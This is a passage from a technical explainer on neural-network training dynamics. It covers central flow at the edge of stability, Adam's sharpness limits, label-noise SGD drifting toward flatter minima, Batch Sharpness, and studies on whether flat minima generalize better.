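The first term is the rise that the loss gradient alone would cause, and the second is the reduction from the oscillation. For the two to cancel,

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

The resulting differential equation is the central flow. It predicts the size of the oscillation as well as the path of its center.

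In the made-up loss, ∇S is (0, 1, 0) and −∇L at a = 0 is (0, ½, ½), so σ² = 1. The update for s gives the same value. If s ends a stretch of training where it began, a² averages exactly 1 over that stretch.

Substituting σ² into the flow shows that the sharpness term cancels only the part of the gradient that points along ∇S. The central flow is thus a projection, in which the weights move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest without raising the sharpness. In the made-up loss, gradient flow would increase s and z equally, while the central flow increases only z. If one unit of time is one step of gradient descent, the loss at the center then falls by 0.025 per unit, compared with 0.05 under gradient flow.

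The full version covers any number of eigenvalues. Below the limit, it follows ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, a matrix replaces σ² and describes how much the weights oscillate in each direction. Three conditions determine this matrix: no eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the weights may oscillate only in directions whose eigenvalue equals 2/η, and no variance may be negative. If the loss gradient starts to lower the sharpness on its own, the flow leaves the limit and becomes gradient flow again.

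On this account, the learning rate η changes the path of the weights only by confining them to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η. It also sets how fast they move along that path.

The central flow also explains how training makes progress while the loss jumps up and down. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss at the center never rises. The measured loss is higher than the loss at the center because the actual weights are on the walls of the valley. With one oscillating direction, the two losses differ by σ²/η on average, which is 10 in the made-up example.

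The derivation of the flow is heuristic because it takes as given the observation that sharpness hovers. Damian and colleagues had earlier proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent follows a similar projected path.

### How accurate the central flow is

Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on a convolutional network, a ResNet, a Vision Transformer, an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba sequence model. They trained the first three on part of CIFAR-10 and the others on an artificial sorting task, using both squared loss and cross-entropy.

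In most of these settings, the flow's weights stayed close to the actual weights over long periods, much closer than gradient flow's did. Its predictions on individual examples generally matched the network's. The flow also predicted the variance of the oscillation, even with three eigenvalues at the limit. These matches are stronger evidence than a matching loss curve, since two networks can have the same loss but behave differently.

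The flow has several limits, most of which Cohen and colleagues state themselves:

- **Cost.** Simulating it requires repeated estimates of the top eigenvectors and the gradients of their eigenvalues, which is feasible only for small networks and datasets.
- **Large learning rates.** The error grows with η. At very large rates, training sometimes diverges when the flow does not.
- **Cross-entropy.** The flow is often less accurate than with squared loss, because large spikes and higher-order terms cause more trouble.
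- **ReLU and max pooling.** These components make the loss less smooth. In one test, accuracy fell as the network's units changed from a smooth function to ReLU.
- **Batches and momentum.** The 2024 version covers only full-batch training without momentum.

Cohen and colleagues expect the flow to hold for larger networks too, because others have seen the edge of stability at larger scales, but they lacked the resources to test it. The theory also treats the loss as a black box. It predicts how the learning rate limits sharpness, but not how that limit affects what the network learns.

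### Newer models of the same motion

The central flow holds sharpness exactly at 2/η, so it misses the first overshoot and the swings that follow. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, describes these with three linked equations, one each for the center, the direction of the oscillation and its size. The equation for the size a is

da/dt = (S − 2/η)a,

where one step of gradient descent takes a time of η. The oscillation needs time to grow after the sharpness crosses the limit, and this delay produces the overshoot.

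Edge Flow also takes less computation to simulate. Its coarsest form needs about three times as much computation as gradient descent. Marion tested it on three kinds of image network with both losses, using 1,000 images from four classes, and it reproduced the overshoot in every case. In a smaller network, simulating the center with finer steps removed the loss spikes but left the control of sharpness intact. The spikes may therefore be a side effect of large steps and play no role in keeping training stable.

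Another model, rod flow, treats two consecutive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint, length and direction. In Marion's tests, the original version failed to detect the start of the edge of stability, and its sharpness drifted above the limit. Regis and Chewi (2026) fixed this in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. They compared the models on three networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. The new rod flow stayed three to four times closer to gradient descent than the next-best model on two of the networks, while central flow was slightly better on the third, a Vision Transformer.

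According to the same paper, rod flow averages over the bounce from one step to the next, while central flow also averages over the slower rise and fall of sharpness. In a run with two eigenvalues at the limit, averaging rod flow's oscillation over 250 steps nearly reproduced the matrix that central flow predicts.

The models become less accurate as more eigenvalues reach the limit. In a longer run, their errors grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached it and about twofold when a third did. Even then, rod flow and central flow stayed more than ten times closer to the actual weights than gradient flow did. Regis and Chewi also derived central flows for momentum and Adam, which removes one limitation of the 2024 theory. The models still describe only full-batch training.

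### Adam and RMSProp

RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each parameter's slope by the same √v as Adam. On a parabola with curvature h, its step size is η/√v, so it is stable if h/√v is below 2/η. With many parameters, the limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of

P^(−1/2)·H·P^(−1/2),

where P is the diagonal matrix of the denominators, √v + ε.

Adam's momentum raises the limit further. At the threshold, a weight on a parabola flips between x and −x without growing or shrinking. Each step must then move it by −2x, which requires an averaged gradient m of 2x/η. The previous average had the same size and the opposite sign, so Adam's update for m gives

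m = −β₁m + (1 − β₁)Sx.

Solving for S gives

S = (2/η)·(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

For the usual β₁ of 0.9, the fraction is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so the limit is 38/η. Averaging makes a gradient that alternates in sign 19 times smaller, so Adam tolerates 19 times as much curvature. (Ordinary momentum, as defined earlier, adds gradients without the factor 1 − β, and its limit at β = 0.9 is 3.8/η.)

Measurements agree with this calculation. Cohen and others found the threshold for Adam experimentally in 2022, according to Regis and Chewi's *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026). In Regis and Chewi's November tests, Adam's preconditioned sharpness stayed within a few percent of 38/η on all three networks.

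This limit doesn't cap the ordinary sharpness. If oscillations make the gradients larger, v grows and the steps shrink, so the weights can stay stable where the loss is steeper. In an RMSProp run in Regis and Chewi's May paper, the preconditioned sharpness hovered at 2/η while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. Adam and RMSProp can therefore enter regions that gradient descent with a fixed learning rate would have to leave.

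Gradient descent could enter those regions with a smaller learning rate, but it would have to take small steps in every direction. Suppose two parameters have separate curvatures of 10,000 and 1. Gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.0002 for both, whereas an adaptive method can use learning rates of up to 0.0002 for the first and 2 for the second.

Adaptive optimizers also lower the curvature, however. Cohen and colleagues first analyzed a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all parameters. At the edge of stability, its actual step size averages 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever the learning rate. The learning rate instead controls how strongly the oscillation lowers the sharpness. When they removed this reduction in sharpness from the central flow, training entered sharper regions, the steps became smaller, and progress was slower in the long run. They found the same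 for full RMSProp.

Full RMSProp also restrains a different measure of curvature than gradient descent does. In the limit of large η and small β₂, Cohen and colleagues' equations penalize the smallest sum of entries that a diagonal matrix D can have if 2D − H has no negative eigenvalues, where H is the Hessian. If the Hessian is itself diagonal with positive entries, this sum is half the total curvature over all parameters. Gradient descent restrains only the eigenvalues that reach its limit, so the two optimizers can favor different exact fits even if both reduce curvature.

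### Why sharpness rises at all

None of these models explains progressive sharpening. The central flow describes what happens when following the loss gradient would raise the sharpness, but it doesn't explain why this is so often the case. Cohen and colleagues called progressive sharpening theoretically unexplained, and in May 2026 Regis and Chewi wrote that existing theory still didn't fully explain it. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

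In September, Lee and Lee (2026) narrowed down the cause in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 from fixed starting points, using batches of 4,096 images. They compared ten non-adaptive optimizers, including SGD and several forms of momentum, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1.

Momentum can multiply the total effect of each gradient, so Lee and Lee adjusted the learning rates to compensate. The sharpness curves of all ten optimizers then nearly coincided until each approached its own limit. The shared curve's shape differed between architectures. Progressive sharpening therefore seems to come from the network and the task, while the optimizer determines where it stops.

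Sharpening didn't occur in every run. At the lowest learning rates, the sharpness was lower after 200,000 steps than at the start, but the loss had barely fallen, so these runs had covered only the beginning of the path. These experiments show what progressive sharpening depends on, but not how it follows from the structure of a network. Without a derivation from that structure, the theory can't predict from the network and data alone whether a given learning rate will ever restrict which exact fit training reaches.

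## Gradient noise and movement among solutions with zero loss

Full-batch gradient descent stops once it reaches an exact fit that is flat enough for its learning rate. If the gradient stays noisy, the weights keep fluctuating around the set of exact fits, and these fluctuations slowly move them along that set.

### Two timescales

Suppose we add label noise to the earlier model, which multiplies its input by xy and has the loss ½(xy − 1)². At every step, the label is 1 + δ instead of 1, where δ is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. Unlike wrong labels in a fixed dataset, which a large network could memorize, these errors are new at each step and average to zero.

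When steps are small, each one multiplies the error in xy by about 1 − ηS, where S is the sharpness. The difference x² − y² determines which exact fit the run is near. With or without noise, each step multiplies this difference by 1 − η²r², where r is the error measured against the current label. Without noise, r goes to zero and the difference stops changing, but label noise keeps r² near 0.25 even when xy fits the clean label exactly, so the difference keeps shrinking.

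For η = 0.01 and a start near (3, 1/3), the error shrinks by about 9% per step, so the run reaches the valley floor within a few dozen steps. The difference x² − y² shrinks by only about 0.0025% per step.

| Steps | Nearby exact fit | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.00, 0.33) | 9.11 |
| 40,000 | (1.86, 0.54) | 3.75 |
| 80,000 | (1.31, 0.76) | 2.31 |
| 160,000 | (1.04, 0.96) | 2.01 |

The run drifts toward (1, 1), the flattest exact fit. The number of steps needed to reach the valley is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the number needed to drift along it is proportional to 1/η². Halving η therefore doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

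### Why jitter across the valley lowers curvature

The weights drift along the valley even though the noise has no preferred direction along it and the gradient on the valley floor is zero. The cause is the same as in self-stabilization. A displacement a in a direction with curvature h adds the term ½a²·∇h to the gradient, and this term doesn't average out.

The size of the jitter follows from a short calculation. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, and let each batch contain one example. For the squared loss, the gradient on an example is the model's error times the gradient of its output. At an exact fit the only error left is the label noise, so the covariance of the gradient noise is σ² times the Hessian. In a direction with curvature h, the noise has variance σ²h, and the displacement follows

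a ← (1 − ηh)a + η·(noise).

Its variance V stops changing when V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²h, which gives

V = ησ²/(2 − ηh), or about ησ²/2 for small η.

Steep directions receive more noise but also pull the weights back harder, and for small η the two effects cancel. The jitter is therefore equally large in every direction across the valley. Adding up the extra terms gives an average gradient of

(ησ²/4)·∇tr(H),

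where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues. The walls resist any movement across the valley, but nothing resists movement along it. SGD thus behaves as if the loss included a small penalty on tr(H), and each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to η².

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) identified this mechanism. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is a random walk that is pulled back toward its center, like the jitter above. The analysis covered only about η^−1.6 steps, too few for the weights to move a noticeable distance when η is small. Li, Wang and Arora extended the analysis to the full 1/η² steps in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). They tracked the exact fit that gradient flow would reach from the current weights, instead of following every jitter. As η goes to zero,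 label noise makes this point follow a deterministic path that lowers tr(H).

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, found a stronger penalty on the sharpest directions when the learning rate isn't tiny. This follows from the formula for V, in which the jitter is twice as large at h = 1/η as in a flat direction and grows without limit as h approaches 2/η. When the largest eigenvalue is close to 2/η, the penalty acts mainly on that eigenvalue. The penalty's overall strength is proportional to ησ²/B, where B is the batch size, so larger learning rates and smaller batches both strengthen it. Momentum of 0.9 strengthens it tenfold if the learning rate stays the same.

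These theorems guarantee at most that training approaches a point where the penalty has zero slope along the valley, which may not be where the penalty is lowest. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for the networks it studies, label-noise SGD comes close to the lowest tr(H) of any exact fit with high probability. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², up to a logarithmic factor.

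Damian and colleagues also tested whether label noise could move a real network away from a solution that fits the training data exactly but generalizes poorly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or weight decay, from two starting points that classified every training image correctly. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. They produced the second by making the network memorize random labels and then training it on the true ones, which gave a test accuracy of 48%.

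They then ran SGD with batches of 256 and flipped each label with probability 0.2. From the first starting point, test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD from a random start, and from the second it came within one percentage point of it. Test accuracy and tr(H) were strongly correlated throughout. These results are good evidence that the drift happens in a practical network, but weaker evidence that lower curvature caused the better accuracy, because the noise may have changed other properties of the network too.

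### When the noise vanishes

Ordinary SGD adds no noise to the labels, so with the squared loss, every example's gradient is zero at an exact fit, and so is every batch's. Damian and colleagues point out that SGD therefore stays at a bad exact fit if it starts there.

SGD can still move parallel to the set of zero-loss solutions before it fits the data exactly, but this movement shrinks as the loss falls. In the product model without label noise, a run from (3, 0.4) with η = 0.01 changes x² − y² by only about 0.002% in total.

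With the logistic loss, the gradient noise shrinks as the scores grow but never reaches zero. If each label flips with probability p, however, the average loss on an example is lowest at a finite score, log((1 − p)/p), which is about 1.39 for p = 0.2. Minimizing the loss then no longer requires the weights to grow forever, and the theory of drift along a valley applies again.

SGD minimizes tr(H) under label noise, and under other noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian, but not under every kind of noise. Li and colleagues showed that noise of equal size in every direction penalizes the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues, and also makes the weights wander randomly along the valley. For batch noise in general, there may be no fixed penalty. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which SGD circles forever.

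### Adam's penalty

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* extends this analysis to Adam. With label noise, the average squared slope for parameter j is σ²Hⱼⱼ at an exact fit, where Hⱼⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. Adam divides that parameter's steps by the root of this average, so the variance of its jitter becomes proportional to 1/√Hⱼⱼ. The extra gradient is then proportional to

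Σ ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ = 2·∇Σ√Hⱼⱼ.

SGD's penalty, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, and Adam's, tr(Diag(H)^½), is the sum of their square roots. The square root makes Adam's penalty more sensitive to changes in small entries than in large ones. Lowering an entry from 1 to 0 reduces both penalties by 1, but lowering one from 100 to 99 reduces SGD's by 1 and Adam's by only about 0.05.

The proof assumes a small learning rate η, a smooth loss, bounded gradients and exact fits that form a smooth surface. It also assumes that 1 − β₂ is proportional to η², so that Adam's average of squared gradients changes about as slowly as the weights drift. At a learning rate of 0.001, the default β₂ of 0.999 makes 1 − β₂ a thousand times as large as η², so it is unclear how well the theory describes standard settings. β₁ doesn't affect the penalty as long as it stays well below 1.

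The penalty also depends on ε. When ε is much larger than the typical noisy slope, the penalty becomes proportional to tr(H), like SGD's. Similarly, on separable data, Adam acts like gradient descent once the gradients fall below ε.

### Sparse weights in diagonal networks

The two penalties take a simple form in a diagonal linear network with weights wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Suppose every input is +1 or −1. The slope of the output with respect to uᵢ is then 2uᵢ or −2uᵢ, so the matching diagonal entry of the Hessian is 4uᵢ². For vᵢ it is 4vᵢ². This gives

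tr(H) = 4·Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) and tr(Diag(H)^½) = 2·Σ(|uᵢ| + |vᵢ|).

For a given wᵢ, both sums are smallest when uᵢ or vᵢ is zero, since making both nonzero adds to the penalty without changing wᵢ. The other parameter then has size √|wᵢ|. SGD's penalty becomes 4·Σ|wᵢ|, four times the ℓ1 norm, and Adam's becomes 2·Σ√|wᵢ|.

If the data require only that w₁ + w₂ = 2, the penalties compare as follows, with the constant factors left out.

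| Exact fit | SGD: sum of sizes | Adam: sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.93 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

SGD's penalty is the same for all these fits, so where SGD ends depends on where it starts. Adam's penalty favors the sparse fits (2, 0) and (0, 2). It is flat at (1, 1), so the drift could in principle stop there, but any small imbalance between the weights would grow.

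The penalties also depend on the size of the inputs, which can change the solution they favor. For the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the second input is 2, so the second weight counts four times as much as the first in tr(H). SGD's penalty is then proportional to |w₁| + 4|w₂|, and the exact fit with the lowest penalty is (5, 0). Gradient flow from a tiny start, as shown earlier, approaches (0, 2.5). Both solutions are sparse, but on the input (2, −1) they predict 10 and −2.5.

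Label noise can also undo the effect of a large initialization. If the parameters start large, gradient descent on a diagonal network behaves like ordinary linear regression. Li and colleagues proved that it then needs a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, d. With label noise, SGD can start almost anywhere and recover a vector with k nonzero weights from only about k·log d examples. Training takes longer, though, because the drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

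*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* tested the prediction about Adam on a problem with 10,000 weights, of which 50 were nonzero. Adam's test loss dropped sharply toward zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the training set grew. The experiment also included optimizers that divide by vᵏ, where k = 0 corresponds to SGD and k = ½ to Adam. According to the theory, these optimizers penalize Σ|wᵢ|^(1−k).

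Even a small positive k produced the same sudden recovery as Adam, which supports the claim that dividing by past gradients is responsible. The result is weaker evidence that the penalty is the whole explanation, because at k = 0.01, the lowest positive value tested, the predicted penalty is almost the same as SGD's. A slightly smaller exponent does break ties in favor of sparse solutions, but Adam-like scaling may also help in other ways, such as by changing how quickly the weights converge.

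In matrix factorization, by contrast, Adam had a higher test error than SGD, with similar training error. The same paper trained linear networks with two and five layers to recover a low-rank matrix, again with label noise. As predicted, Adam reached a lower tr(Diag(H)^½) than SGD but a higher tr(H). These runs used the default β₂ with a learning rate of 0.001, so the theory's prediction about curvature held outside the regime the proof covers.

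According to the paper, Gatmiry and colleagues proved in 2023 that minimizing tr(H) in this problem is roughly the same as minimizing the nuclear norm, which helps to recover low-rank matrices. Adam's penalty is not connected to the nuclear norm in this way, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, a Hessian with eigenvalues 4 and 0 has a trace of 4 in any coordinates. If its eigenvectors lie along the axes, its diagonal entries are 4 and 0, and Adam's penalty is 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the entries are 2 and 2, and the penalty is 2.83. Adam's bias therefore helps when the true solution is simple in the network's own coordinates, as a sparse vector is in a diagonal network, but a low-rank matrix need not be simple in this sense because it may have few zero entries.

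### Batch Sharpness

Batch noise can limit curvature without label noise, as long as the loss is still well above zero. Sharpness then usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a measure that does level off at 2/η. The one they found, Batch Sharpness, is

E[g_Bᵀ·H_B·g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²],

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch B, and E is the average over batches. It measures the curvature of each batch's own loss in the direction of the step that SGD takes on that batch.

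The value 2/η marks the point where steps stop helping. On a parabola, a step of −ηg_B changes the batch's loss by

−η‖g_B‖² + ½η²·g_Bᵀ·H_B·g_B.

This change, averaged over batches, is negative if Batch Sharpness is below 2/η and positive if it is above. The Hessian of the full loss averages out the differences between batches, so the full loss can look flat even when the loss on individual batches curves steeply along their own gradients.

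Andreyev and Beneventano trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Batch Sharpness rose during training and then hovered around 2/η for a range of architectures, learning rates and batch sizes. SGD with a fixed learning rate oscillates even on a parabola with low curvature, so oscillation alone would not prove that curvature was limiting training. To test whether it was, they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training. The loss spiked only if Batch Sharpness had already reached 2/η.

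Momentum makes the limit depend on batch size. With full batches, momentum β raises the limit on sharpness to 2(1 + β)/η. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that Batch Sharpness levels off near this value for large batches but near 2(1 − β)/η for small ones. For β = 0.9, the two levels are 3.8/η and 0.2/η.

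Their explanation is that momentum adds up past gradients. A gradient that flips sign at every step largely cancels itself, so the oscillation weakens. Random noise doesn't cancel this way, and momentum can multiply each gradient's effect by up to 1/(1 − β), which at β = 0.9 is like making the learning rate ten times as large. In one test with batches of four, SGD with η = 0.01 and momentum with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 reached about the same sharpness. The weights in the two runs still followed different paths, so similar sharpness didn't mean the runs had found the same solution. The experiments used the squared loss on fairly simple image tasks, and for momentum there is no proof that Batch Sharpness determines stability.

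### How far below 2/η sharpness settles

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the gap between 2/η and the sharpness that SGD reaches without momentum. It depends on three quantities:

- p is the rate at which following the loss gradient would raise the sharpness, −∇L·∇S.
- q is the squared length of ∇S, leaving out its component along the top eigenvector of the Hessian.
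- s² is the variance of the batch gradient along that eigenvector.

As in the central flow, holding the sharpness steady fixes the average squared oscillation, a², at 2p/q, and noise doesn't change this value. If y is the difference between the sharpness and 2/η, one step gives

a ← −(1 + ηy)a − η·(noise).

Noise adds η²s² to the average of a² at every step. For that average to stay at 2p/q, the rest of the update has to shrink it by the same amount, so y must be negative. Solving for y, with small terms dropped, gives

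sharpness ≈ 2/η − η·q·s²/(4p).

In full-batch training, s² is zero and the gap disappears. With smaller batches, the noise causes more of the oscillation, and the sharpness settles at a lower value.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss and η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000, and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, the sharpness fell from about 202 with full batches to about 131 with batches of 50. The formula predicts that the gap shrinks like 1/b for batch size b if p and q stay the same. In the fully connected network, the measured gap shrank like 1/b^1.27 and the noise variance like 1/b^1.21.

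These tests support the dependence on batch size but don't verify the size of the gap. Calculating that size requires the value of p on the smooth average path, and the values measured at SGD's actual weights were often negative. The dependence on the learning rate is less clear. With p, q and s² fixed, the gap should grow in proportion to η, but in the experiments it shrank from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02. Liao and colleagues attribute this to changes in p and q, which the formula treats as constant.

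The formula also does not apply to runs that never reach the limit. When trained with cross-entropy, the convolutional network reached a peak sharpness of about 95, which then fell to about 15, whatever the batch size.

### Implicit gradient regularization

Another way to explain the effect of finite steps is to compare gradient descent with gradient flow on a slightly different loss. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Barrett and Dherin named this effect implicit gradient regularization in 2020, and Smith and colleagues studied it for SGD in 2021.

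Gradient flow turns as the gradient changes, whereas a step of gradient descent goes straight. Over a time η, the flow moves the weights by about −ηg + ½η²Hg, where g is the gradient, while gradient descent moves them by −ηg. The difference disappears, up to smaller terms, if the flow follows the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖g‖²,

because the gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg. Gradient descent with small steps therefore acts like gradient flow with a penalty on steep slopes. In the product model, this penalty accounts for the factor 1 − η²r² that shrinks x² − y².

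For SGD, the corresponding penalty is η/4 times the average squared norm of the batch gradients. This average equals ‖g‖² plus the variance of the batch gradients. With label noise, the variance at an exact fit is σ²·tr(H)/B, so the penalty matches the one derived from the jitter. Without label noise, all the gradients are zero at an exact fit, so the penalty can't favor one exact fit over another, though it can still change the path SGD takes to reach one.

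Adam's slow average of squared gradients can reverse the sign of the penalty. This average lags behind the current gradient by about β₂/(1 − β₂) steps, or 999 with the default settings, while the average of gradients lags by only about nine. The denominator therefore reflects older slopes, so Adam takes shorter steps than sign descent in directions where slopes have been shrinking and longer steps where they have been growing. Cattaneo and colleagues showed in 2024 that full-batch Adam with β₁ below β₂ tends toward sharper regions for this kind of reason.

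Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, added batch noise to the analysis. With large batches, raising β₂ strengthens the tendency toward sharp regions, so under their theory, β₁ should be close to β₂. With small batches, the noise terms reverse this effect and a larger β₂ can offset the tendency, which makes the usual choice of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 reasonable. The switch should occur near a batch size set by the ratio of gradient noise to gradient size. Their language model experiments, which included small overfitting runs and a larger single-pass run, matched the direction of these predictions.

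Cattaneo and Shigida's approximation need not conflict with the result that Adam lowers tr(Diag(H)^½), because the two theories cover different stretches of training. The approximation holds for a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while the drift along the exact fits takes about 1/η² steps. Adam could move toward sharper regions before it fits the data exactly and, if enough noise remains, toward flatter ones afterward.

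Implicit gradient regularization breaks down at the edge of stability. On a parabola with curvature S, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS, while gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies it by e^(−ηS − η²S²/2) in the same time. For ηS = 0.1, both factors are about 0.90. For ηS = 2, the true factor is −1, so the weights bounce back and forth forever. The modified flow instead predicts a factor of about 0.02, which means almost immediate convergence. No modified loss can reproduce the bouncing, however many correction terms it includes, because a gradient flow in one dimension can't jump across a minimum. The central flow avoids this problem because it describes only the average path.

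### Large steps in diagonal networks

In theory by Even and colleagues on sparse regression with diagonal linear networks, large steps systematically improve SGD but harm gradient descent. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this earlier work.

The update rule suggests why. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the weight wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². One step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, so it multiplies their product by

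1 − 4η²gᵢ².

With infinitely small steps, the product uᵢvᵢ keeps its starting value, and a smaller value leads to sparser solutions. Finite steps shrink the product during training, which has much the same effect as starting with smaller parameters.

With single-example SGD and inputs of +1 or −1, all the slopes gᵢ have the same size at each step, so every product shrinks by the same factor and the network moves toward the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. In full-batch gradient descent, the slopes tend to be largest for the weights that should end up nonzero, because averaging over examples cancels much of the slope for the other weights. The products for the weights with the largest slopes shrink the most. Weights with smaller products take longer to grow, so large full-batch steps slow the growth of the weights that a sparse solution needs.

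García Malaxechebarría and colleagues also directly studied SGD with large steps, using a new random example at each step. They proved that when the number of weights is large, a deterministic equation predicts both the loss and the trace of the Hessian throughout training. In their simulations with large steps, the loss sometimes rose sharply while the curvature dropped, much as in a catapult.

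## Whether flatter solutions behave differently on new inputs

Large learning rates and gradient noise both push training toward flatter exact fits. Greater flatness does not necessarily affect predictions, because a flat solution and a sharp one may compute the same function.

In the product model, with the loss ½(xy − 1)², all exact fits make the same predictions, although their sharpness, x² + y², can take any value from 2 upward. The drift that label noise caused in this model therefore lowered the sharpness but left the function essentially unchanged.

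The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 shows the reverse, since its exact fits are all equally sharp but make different predictions.

### The rescaling argument

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed that we can rescale a ReLU network's weights without changing its outputs, just as we can rescale x and y without changing the product xy. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so in a network with one hidden layer, dividing the second layer's weights by α cancels the effect of multiplying the first layer's weights by α.

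This rescaling divides the second derivatives between first-layer weights by α² and multiplies those between second-layer weights by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, some choice of α makes the sharpness as large as we like. Any such exact fit can therefore be made much sharper without changing how well it generalizes. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each hidden unit can have its own α.

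Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. One uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low, but Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling makes this volume infinite for every nontrivial minimum of such a network. In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once. More generally, a change of variables can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp, so a claim about flatness means little without a stated choice of parameters.

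The argument proves that sharp copies exist, but not that optimizers reach them. Dinh and colleagues acknowledged that among the minima found in practice, those that generalize well tend to be flatter.

### Measures that rescaling can't change

One reply is to use adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021. It perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the product model, raising both x and y by 1% increases xy by about 2% at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), so the two solutions have the same adaptive sharpness.

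Transformers have further symmetries. Their attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so we can multiply one by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the other. This mixes weights together instead of scaling each one separately, and adaptive sharpness doesn't account for it. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) introduced geodesic sharpness, which does. On large vision transformers and language models, it correlated more strongly with generalization than any earlier measure they knew of.

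### Sharpness and accuracy in trained networks

Early evidence suggested that flatter solutions generalize better. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 possible predictors of generalization in 2019, and that sharpness measures performed best. Those experiments used convolutional networks and small image datasets.

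In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on newer models. They used a rank correlation that is 1 if sharper models always have higher test error and −1 if they always have lower. They also tested the models on shifted data, such as sketches of objects for models trained on photographs.

| Models | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
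|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, mostly fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction | Negative: flatter models did worse |
| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 and −0.36 for the measures highlighted | No clear trend |
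| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | As low as −0.68 | No clear trend |

The BERT comparison comes closest to a choice among similar solutions, because the runs differed only in their random seed. The resulting models had nearly the same error on ordinary test data, but their error ranged from about 45% to 95% on one test set with a shifted distribution. Sharpness did not predict which models would fail.

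The learning rate probably explains the CLIP result. Higher learning rates produced flatter models, but they also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. Sharpness may therefore have reflected the learning rate more than any useful property of the solution.

The ImageNet models didn't necessarily fit their training data exactly, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones tended to have lower test error. This pattern didn't hold across ResNets trained with different augmentation, and it didn't hold consistently for vision transformers even when the augmentation was the same.

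*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, 2025) gives another reason to expect exceptions. It showed on artificial classification tasks that a tighter decision boundary can increase sharpness even when the model generalizes perfectly. A solution may be sharp because the function it computes requires a tight boundary.

### Training networks away from flatness

Correlations can't establish whether flatness causes better predictions. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, studied this question using grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data long before it generalizes. They trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic for a million steps and measured relative flatness, which combines the last layer's curvature with the size of its weights. By this measure, the solution was sharp during memorization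 and much flatter around the time generalization began.

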